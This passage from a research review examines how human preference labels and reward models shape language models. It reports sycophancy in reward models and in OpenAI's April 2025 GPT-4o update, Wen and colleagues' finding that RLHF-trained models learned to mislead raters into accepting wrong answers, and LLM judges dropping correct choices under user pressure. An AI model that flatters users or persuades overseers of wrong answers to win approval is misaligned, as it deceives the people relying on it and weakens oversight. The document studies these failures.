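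Some judges depended on those reasons to catch the false claim. When Wu had them first state a choice without giving reasons, acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four of the fifteen, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still caught nearly every false claim.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated the judge's choice, but added that the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider. The median judge abandoned its choice 91% of the time. This figure covers thirteen of the fifteen judges, because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. A judge can therefore abandon its choice when a user objects, even if it has been told correctly what it chose. The judges included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current rates could differ.

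### Training on swapped labels

In the third experiment, Wu deliberately swapped labels in Anthropic's public dataset and trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The reward margin, the chosen answer's average lead in score over the rejected one, halved for the smaller model when about 16% of the labels were wrong and for the larger one when about 33% were. Accuracy in predicting raters' choices hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

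The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If 90% of raters prefer answer A, its reward is 2.20 higher than the other answer's. Swapping 16% of the labels at random cuts A's share to 77% and its lead to 1.22. A stays ahead until half the labels are swapped, and the accuracy check depends only on which answer is ahead.

A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the rewards, and in reinforcement learning a developer could compensate with a weaker penalty. But the noise also changed some of the order. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model reversed about 11% of its original preferences, and with 30% it reversed about 20%. When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the benefit shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%, where random swaps leave no information in the labels. Even then, the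 reward model's scores kept rising with N, and its ranking of answers had a correlation of 0.39 with their length.

Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins nearly eliminated the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the widest margins left it largely intact. Wu sees this as a warning, because AI judges accepted false claims more readily when their preference was weak, and people's weak preferences may be just as unstable.

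However, Wu reversed every label in the group, which created a shared error, whereas hesitant raters would probably split on a close pair. The reward models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tolerated random noise that probably fell mostly on close pairs. On such pairs, hesitation itself seems less of a danger than influences, such as length or position, that push hesitant raters in the same direction.

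### What agreement rates measure

Developers rarely ask the same rater twice. Their usual quality check is the agreement rate, which measures how often two people give the same label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, report it for two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, as kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

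With two equally likely options, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. The kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also count large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages:

| Labels | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Raters and researchers | 77% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Raters and other raters | about 73% |
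| Anthropic, 2022 | Raters and researchers | about 63% |
| Part of Anthropic's data, relabelled for Wu | New raters and original labels | 56% |
| HelpSteer2 | Raters and other raters | kappa 0.39 |
| MultiPref | Raters and other raters | kappa 0.27 |

A low rate can expose guessing or unclear instructions, but a high one can't show that raters are right. If a share p of the pool picks answer A, two raters agree with probability

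p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement between raters is 82% whether 90% of them pick the correct answer or 90% share a misconception and pick the wrong one. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because it is 50% both when half the raters firmly prefer brief answers and half firmly prefer detailed ones, and when all of them choose at random.

Pooling many labels makes the result more repeatable but doesn't remove errors that the labels share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its preference labels into random halves and compared the results. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled as such and 0.966 when they weren't. Any shared error would have been in both halves, so the comparison couldn't have revealed it.

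Agreement between raters can vary with how far apart in time they label the same text. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three people reached a kappa of 0.98 on texts they all labelled within the same minute, but 33 points less on texts they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches had both longer gaps and more signs of inattention, so the timing itself may not be the cause. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the raters were working through the texts together.

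Matching labels may also reflect different judgements. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people decided whether one statement follows from another and explained why. In about 13% of cases, they gave the same label but had understood the text differently.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found raters on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair:

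| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
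| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and raters could reasonably prefer either.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. The frequencies support this, but the researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6). They may also have undercounted mistakes. If a long answer contains a false claim that only some raters notice, and the researchers miss it too, the disagreement will appear to be about length.

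*VariErr NLI* (2024) separates mistakes from real differences in judgement by asking the people who made the labels. Four people judged whether statements followed from short texts, explained each label, and later reviewed their own explanations and one another's. On 38% of the 500 items, at least one person rejected a label they had given earlier. Some disagreement remained after self-review, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item. The items came from a set on which earlier labellers had disagreed, so both figures would be lower on ordinary items.

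Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, wants researchers to keep the remaining disagreement instead of averaging it away. It often comes from people who are sure of their answer. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people could choose several labels if they were torn, but they chose just one 83% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement mostly comes from people who have no opinion, at least for this kind of task.

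### Which judgements hold up

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people can judge clear differences in quality. Hosking and colleagues' raters, for example, nearly always marked down answers to the wrong question. Averages can also be very stable. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between the original average ratings of 30 items and those from a new panel of 30 people. With a third panel, which saw slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97. Individual answers may have varied a good deal, but if so the differences largely cancelled out in the averages, as random errors should.

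Even a single rater's scores are partly predictable. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's harm scores for 100 prompts and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its average error was 20 points, compared with 25 when it received the group's average scores instead. If people's scores were mostly non-attitudes, the first 100 would help little in predicting the rest. Some of the gain may come from learning whether a person tends to score high or low.

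Another reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that better statistical methods can account for the instability. Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. Given one contested pair of answers and one that raters agreed on, it identified the contested pair 61.5% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 45.8% for a standard reward model and 50% for guessing. It predicted raters' choices just as accurately as the standard model and was better at detecting disagreement, though it still missed a lot of it.

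Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a wide spread of ratings can have several causes that call for different treatment. A developer should discard non-attitudes, reword questions that people interpret differently, and keep firm disagreements about values. To tell these apart, they suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items and, on more important datasets, rewording some of them. Repeating 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 project.

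They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is far too few to judge an individual if even careful raters change their minds as often as those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. But 20 repeats from each of 100 raters would be enough to estimate the whole pool's stability to within a few percentage points.

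## What reward models learn from biased labels

Even stable labels from careful raters can produce a biased reward model. A label records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so the model can learn to reward any feature that preferred answers tend to share.

### How a weak cue becomes a strong one

Suppose raters care only about thoroughness and pick the more thorough of two answers 80% of the time, whether or not it has bullet points. Thorough answers contain more material, which often ends up in a list. Suppose, then, that when only one answer in a pair has a list, it is the more thorough one 75% of the time. The answer with the list wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of those comparisons.

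A reward model that measured thoroughness perfectly would give no credit for lists. One that detects lists easily but can't detect thoroughness will score an answer with a list higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. When two answers are equally thorough, raters split evenly, but this reward model always scores the one with the list higher. The raters have no bias towards lists, so all of the bias comes from learning.

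If people prefer a feature 55 to 45, a reward model that learns this perfectly gives responses with that feature a slightly higher score. Because the higher score wins, the model chooses the feature in every pair where nothing else differs. Comparing how often people and reward models choose a feature can therefore make an accurate reward model look biased. This can't explain cases where a reward model favours a feature that people tend to reject.

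### Agreement with the user in preference data

One way to look for such cues is to check which features predict raters' choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from all the features at once:

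P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(e1 × f1 + e2 × f2 + … + e23 × f23)

Each f is 1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and each e is the size of that feature's effect. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning. The method depends on GPT-4 recognising each feature, so if it misses a false claim, the rater's choice may be attributed to the wrong feature.

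Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing endorsement of the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time, partly because the plain corrections gave no detail. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately harsh, since each endorsement was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly chose the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

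Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore sorted users' claims by validity before checking whether raters favoured agreement. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points:

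| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. Where raters favoured agreement, they often did so most strongly when the user was right, which weakens the claim that human feedback generally rewards flattery. Chatbot Arena's voters are an important exception on moral questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that labelling methods contribute to these differences, because Arena's voters pick whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment's raters work in a project about values.

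If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model trained on labels that favour justified agreement may still learn to reward agreement itself, even with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train reward models on the three datasets, so they couldn't test this.

Raters may like a sympathetic tone without wanting the answer to agree with the user. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

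### Rewriting answers to isolate a feature

Controlled rewrites show the effect of changing one feature of an answer while the rest stays roughly the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses them to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which here means making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to increase it, then rewrote the results to take it out again. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that both contained any side effects of GPT-4o's editing.

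Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority judgment was used. Four reward models scored the same pairs. All four had been trained on Skywork, a public dataset that mixes human and machine-made labels.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. People therefore leaned slightly against these features, while the reward models leaned towards them. The averages hide large differences between features:

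| Feature | Chosen in the training data when only one answer had it | Preferred by most people in rewritten pairs | Preferred by reward models in rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 65.5% | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Greater length | not reported | 33.7% | 60.1% |

The preference for lists seems to come from people, who liked them just as much when nothing else changed. By contrast, most people rejected jargon when it was the only difference, even though it won slightly more than half the time in the training data. Jargon probably accompanied something else that raters liked, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to score the jargon itself more highly. This is good evidence that training a reward model adds bias beyond the raters' own, although the people who judged the rewrites hadn't made the original labels and may have had different tastes.

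The 39.4% figure probably overstates the reward models' errors, because some of the human majorities were very uncertain. The published agreement rates imply that, among pairs with a clear majority, all three people agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen between the two responses at random. No reward model could reliably predict majorities like these. Agreement was higher on jargon (32%) and highest on vagueness (57%), but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

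To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They kept the original winner and retrained the models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes with ordinary examples added. The models' average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general reward-model test barely changed.

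Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. The change for length was small enough to be due to chance. Disagreement rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for sycophancy, and these increases could also be due to chance. But these reward models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more often than people did, so penalising those features was likely to overcorrect.

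### Overcorrection and the penalty on doubt

Some newer reward models seem to have overcorrected for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, on school mathematics questions. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one that was either similar in length or much longer. The oldest model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but often picked the correct answer when it was longer, apparently because of its length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was longer.

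All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, and doubt was therefore appropriate, the models usually gave the unhedged answer the higher score. The raters in *Relying on the Unreliable* chose hedged answers only 8–9% less often, so the labels may contain a milder version of this bias, although the two figures measure different things.

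Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, h, before it calculates the score. They averaged h over hedged answers, subtracted the average over plain ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging. They then replaced h with

h − (p · h) × p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The method reduced biases related to length, hedging and the order of answers, without significantly lowering general accuracy. It worked less well on sycophancy, and on a tendency to favour the writing styles of particular language models. A likely difficulty with sycophancy is that agreeing with a user who is right looks much like agreeing with one who is wrong, so removing one also damages the other.

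### Finding features that nobody thought to test

Rewrites can test only the features that researchers think of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead use software to find features in the preference data. It converts both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs its input from a few components, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference. On average, about four apply to each pair.

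Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a component is strong and describes the difference in words. A smaller model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the method drops descriptions that don't match the component. Finally, a regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to raters' choices when length is held constant:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)

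The regression fits a, b and c, and b measures the feature's effect. Together, the features provided 67% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, but only 30% on Anthropic's data. In a check on Community Alignment, at least one of a pair's active features matched the rater's written explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random. The method provides little information about accuracy, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding.

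They studied seven datasets and focused on the five in the table below. The other two were PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for Tulu 3. The numbers show how each feature changed an answer's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Examples of features and their effects |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7); uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
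| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9); declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19); refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset (+17); emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance (+10); a joke instead of advice (+3) |

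Raters can choose only between the answers they see, so the features also show which preferences each dataset could measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both told raters to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to discuss subjects such as abortion. Community Alignment had one model write four deliberately varied answers, which differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

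The datasets also conflict. Flippant jokes made raters more likely to prefer an answer in the Reddit and Chatbot Arena data, but less likely in Anthropic's. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's raters strongly disliked it. Developers often combine datasets like these, so the source of each label is another piece of hidden context. Tastes also differ within a dataset. Community Alignment's raters strongly favoured lists overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

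The result on sustainability shows how a reward model could learn the wrong reason for a choice. In one example, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes for environmental reasons. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The answer was probably rejected because the advice was off-topic. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

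### Unsafe votes and relabelling

Refusals had the largest effect of any feature in the Chatbot Arena data. In the strongest examples, one answer refused a harmful or sexual request, the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. A small reward model trained on these votes learned the same preference, and it picked the right answer on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would get 25%.

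Movva and colleagues then reversed up to 1,000 votes, starting with the pairs in which this feature was strongest. Reversing all 1,000 raised accuracy on the safety questions to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. The two data releases they used contained about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a very small share of the labels had a large effect on safety accuracy. The corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Relabelling also replaced the voters' choices with the researchers' judgement.

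*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases in a reward model's scores instead of in the labels. It generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers, tested them by changing the text, and found six likely biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Analysing both the scores and the labels could help locate the source of a bias. If a feature strongly affects the scores but hardly affects raters' choices, the reward model probably didn't get it from the raters alone.

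### Biases from the pretrained model

Reward models usually start as language models, so they bring associations from earlier training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and similar questions.

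Reward models based on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", more highly. The word probabilities of the original language models, before reward-model training, differed in the same way.

The ten reward models had different training data, which might have explained the results. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical labels with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In other runs, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of that gap, and this didn't close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen.

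Another pair of reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, and may also preserve its biases.

Raters can't have caused the difference between two reward models that learned from the same labels. They did influence both, since during training the Llama model moved towards words about relationships and the Gemma model towards words about individual goals. One-word replies are an unusual test, so how much this matters for ordinary answers is less clear. The controlled experiments used small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, although the difference also appeared in public reward models with up to 27 billion.

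### Tracing a bias to its source

A developer who finds a biased reward model can use these methods to narrow down the cause. If the original raters still favour a feature when nothing else differs, the bias is in the labels. If they don't, the reward model has probably learned to reward the feature because it usually accompanies something the raters do favour. The developer then needs pairs in which each answer has only one of the two, such as a vague answer with a list and a thorough one without. If the bias changes when the developer trains a different language model on the same labels, part of it comes from the starting model.

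Sycophancy probably has several sources. Some preference datasets reward it, but Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed. Their result also suggests that the reward model did not strongly penalise sycophancy, because reinforcement learning would otherwise have removed it.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at every published stage of three training processes, including the pretrained models, to find where it originates. Sycophancy is hardest to measure in the pretrained models, because they often continue a text without properly answering the user. The researchers kept only coherent answers that addressed the user's situation, which meant discarding 52% to 85% of the pretrained models' responses.

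## How trained models change when approval is the target

A biased reward model causes harm when it is used to train a language model. Approval usually rises because the training optimizes for it, but researchers can't tell from the rise alone whether the answers improved or only became more pleasing. To find out, they can use tasks where they know the right answers and the raters don't.

### Approval without correctness

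Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main controlled study of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models of about 7 billion parameters each. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems. A choice counted as correct if it matched the verdict of several people who had read the passage without a time limit, and a program if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34 per problem.

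Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models, one task-specific and one general. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the general one from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so they used an automatic substitute that rewarded a program for passing its two easiest tests. In a pilot, raters had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The substitute's scores correlated at 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

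People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the training. The 35 reading raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. The ten programming raters were students who knew Python, and they had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as rejected if the rater was unsure.

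| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so both figures are for wrong answers to the same questions. With the task-specific reward, raters' judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

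In both the reading and programming tasks, at least 71% of raters made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the change. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since reading raters used their full three minutes on both versions of the model, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model's wrong answers were more coherent and seemed better supported. The trained programming model's faulty code was harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that raters wrote.

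Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Nobody varied the time limits, so the study can't show how much time pressure contributed. The limits also applied only to the final judging. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, yet training on that reward raised accepted errors by 24 points. In the programming experiment, the model trained against a rough imitation of human checking, so training on real programmers' labels may give a different result.

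### Missing text in the experiment

A later review of the code casts doubt on how far the reading results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software cut each passage, typically about 5,000 words and word fragments long, to fewer than 500. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no part of the passage.

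The reading model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so the main thing left to learn was how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained models settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, using the newer Llama 3.1. They gave both models the whole passage and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

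Next, they removed the restored text but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the full passage made a large difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step must also have changed the result.

Shortened text affected the programming task less. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also capped the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to follow. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming task or the one with the task-specific reward, and they didn't repeat any of the human judging.

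*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team says that many training systems shorten long texts, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who can't check a long source in time. The second point is reasonable, because reading one of these passages at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, five times the raters' time limit. Hiding most of the passage from the language model is harder to justify, because a developer who wants correct answers would supply the text.

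The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers when a model has learned to persuade them and has little chance of learning the truth. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect when the model can learn both. In the rerun, 28% of the answers were still wrong after training. No raters judged them, so the rerun doesn't show whether these mistakes had become harder to spot, which can happen even as a model becomes more accurate overall.

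Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in deployed products, though the feedback in those cases came from users rather than paid raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

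OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

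A simple formula shows how a useful extra signal can have this effect:

total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

Suppose a user describes a risky business plan, and praise scores 0.5 lower than honest criticism on the main signal but 1 higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight w of 0.2 and the main signal has the remaining 0.8, praise scores 0.2 lower overall and training discourages it. If w is 0.4, praise scores 0.1 higher and training encourages it, even though its score on the main signal hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

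OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results were generally good on offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

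The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' impressions. It relied on the numbers, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so the test partly measured the update by the same kind of feedback that had helped train it. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the A/B test.

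An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, OpenAI said it would also change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy and giving hands-on testing more influence. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B results looked good. For some updates, volunteers would try the model first.

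Both accounts come from OpenAI, the company responsible, and neither includes measurements. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The accounts are good evidence that OpenAI trained on the thumbs data and released a sycophantic model after positive user tests supported the release, but they don't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

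### Users as raters

Users who click a thumbs button are doing a kind of labelling, but unlike paid raters, they get no instructions, training or hidden test questions to monitor their attention. They have no duty to check the answer, and many asked the question because they couldn't judge the answer themselves.

Users also have a personal stake in the answer. Someone who has quarrelled with their sister would probably like to hear that she was wrong, while a paid rater reading about the quarrel has no reason to prefer either side. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the person judging the answer is always the one who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues expected shared false beliefs to favour agreement most under this condition.

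Most users never rate a response, so the data also depend on which users do. Suppose 1,000 mistaken users receive a polite correction, which pleases 600 and annoys 400. If 2% of the pleased users click thumbs-up and 10% of the annoyed ones click thumbs-down, the developer sees 12 good ratings and 40 bad ones. The correction looks like a failure, although it pleased most users. Paid raters avoid this distortion because they have to label every item.

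Users are in some ways better judges than raters because they know what they wanted, while InstructGPT's raters had to guess what other people wanted. Users may also find out whether the advice worked, by running the code or cooking the meal. A developer might get more accurate labels by asking users a week later than by recording their first click, at least from those who reply.

### What voters on comparison sites reward

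Public comparison sites collect users' preferences in a more controlled way. The most debated is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Visitors enter their own prompts and vote on the answers without knowing which models wrote them. The site then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. Developers use the votes for both training and publicity.

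Voters like long, well-formatted answers, so a model can climb the ranking through style. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced an adjustment for this. They added differences in style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + c × style difference)

The site estimates c from the votes together with the models' strengths. For length, the style difference is

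(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An answer of 40 words against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02, because readers would hardly notice the extra 20 words. If c is 1 and one model always writes three times as much as another, the difference is 0.5, and the wordier model would win 62% of votes even if the two were equally strong. The adjustment attributes the extra votes to length and gives both models the same score. The full version also counts headings, lists and bold text.

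GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two smaller models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the ranking. Length had by far the largest effect of the features tested.

Longer answers are often better, as when a mathematics answer includes its working, so the adjustment may also remove some credit for quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials as a better test.

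Tone also affects ratings. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a Google model classified each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some people ask chatbots to insult them for fun. When Arena adjusted for tone and emoji as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Positive answers may also have been better in other ways, so these figures have the same weakness as those for length.

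In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. Models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat also had an advantage. Arena now corrects for both effects by adding terms to its formula, as it does for style.

### The dispute over the rankings

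Some critics think no statistical adjustment can correct for voters who don't check facts. Surge AI, which sells human labelling and so competes for the same customers, cites a voter who preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Such cases certainly occur, but a hand-picked example can't show how often.

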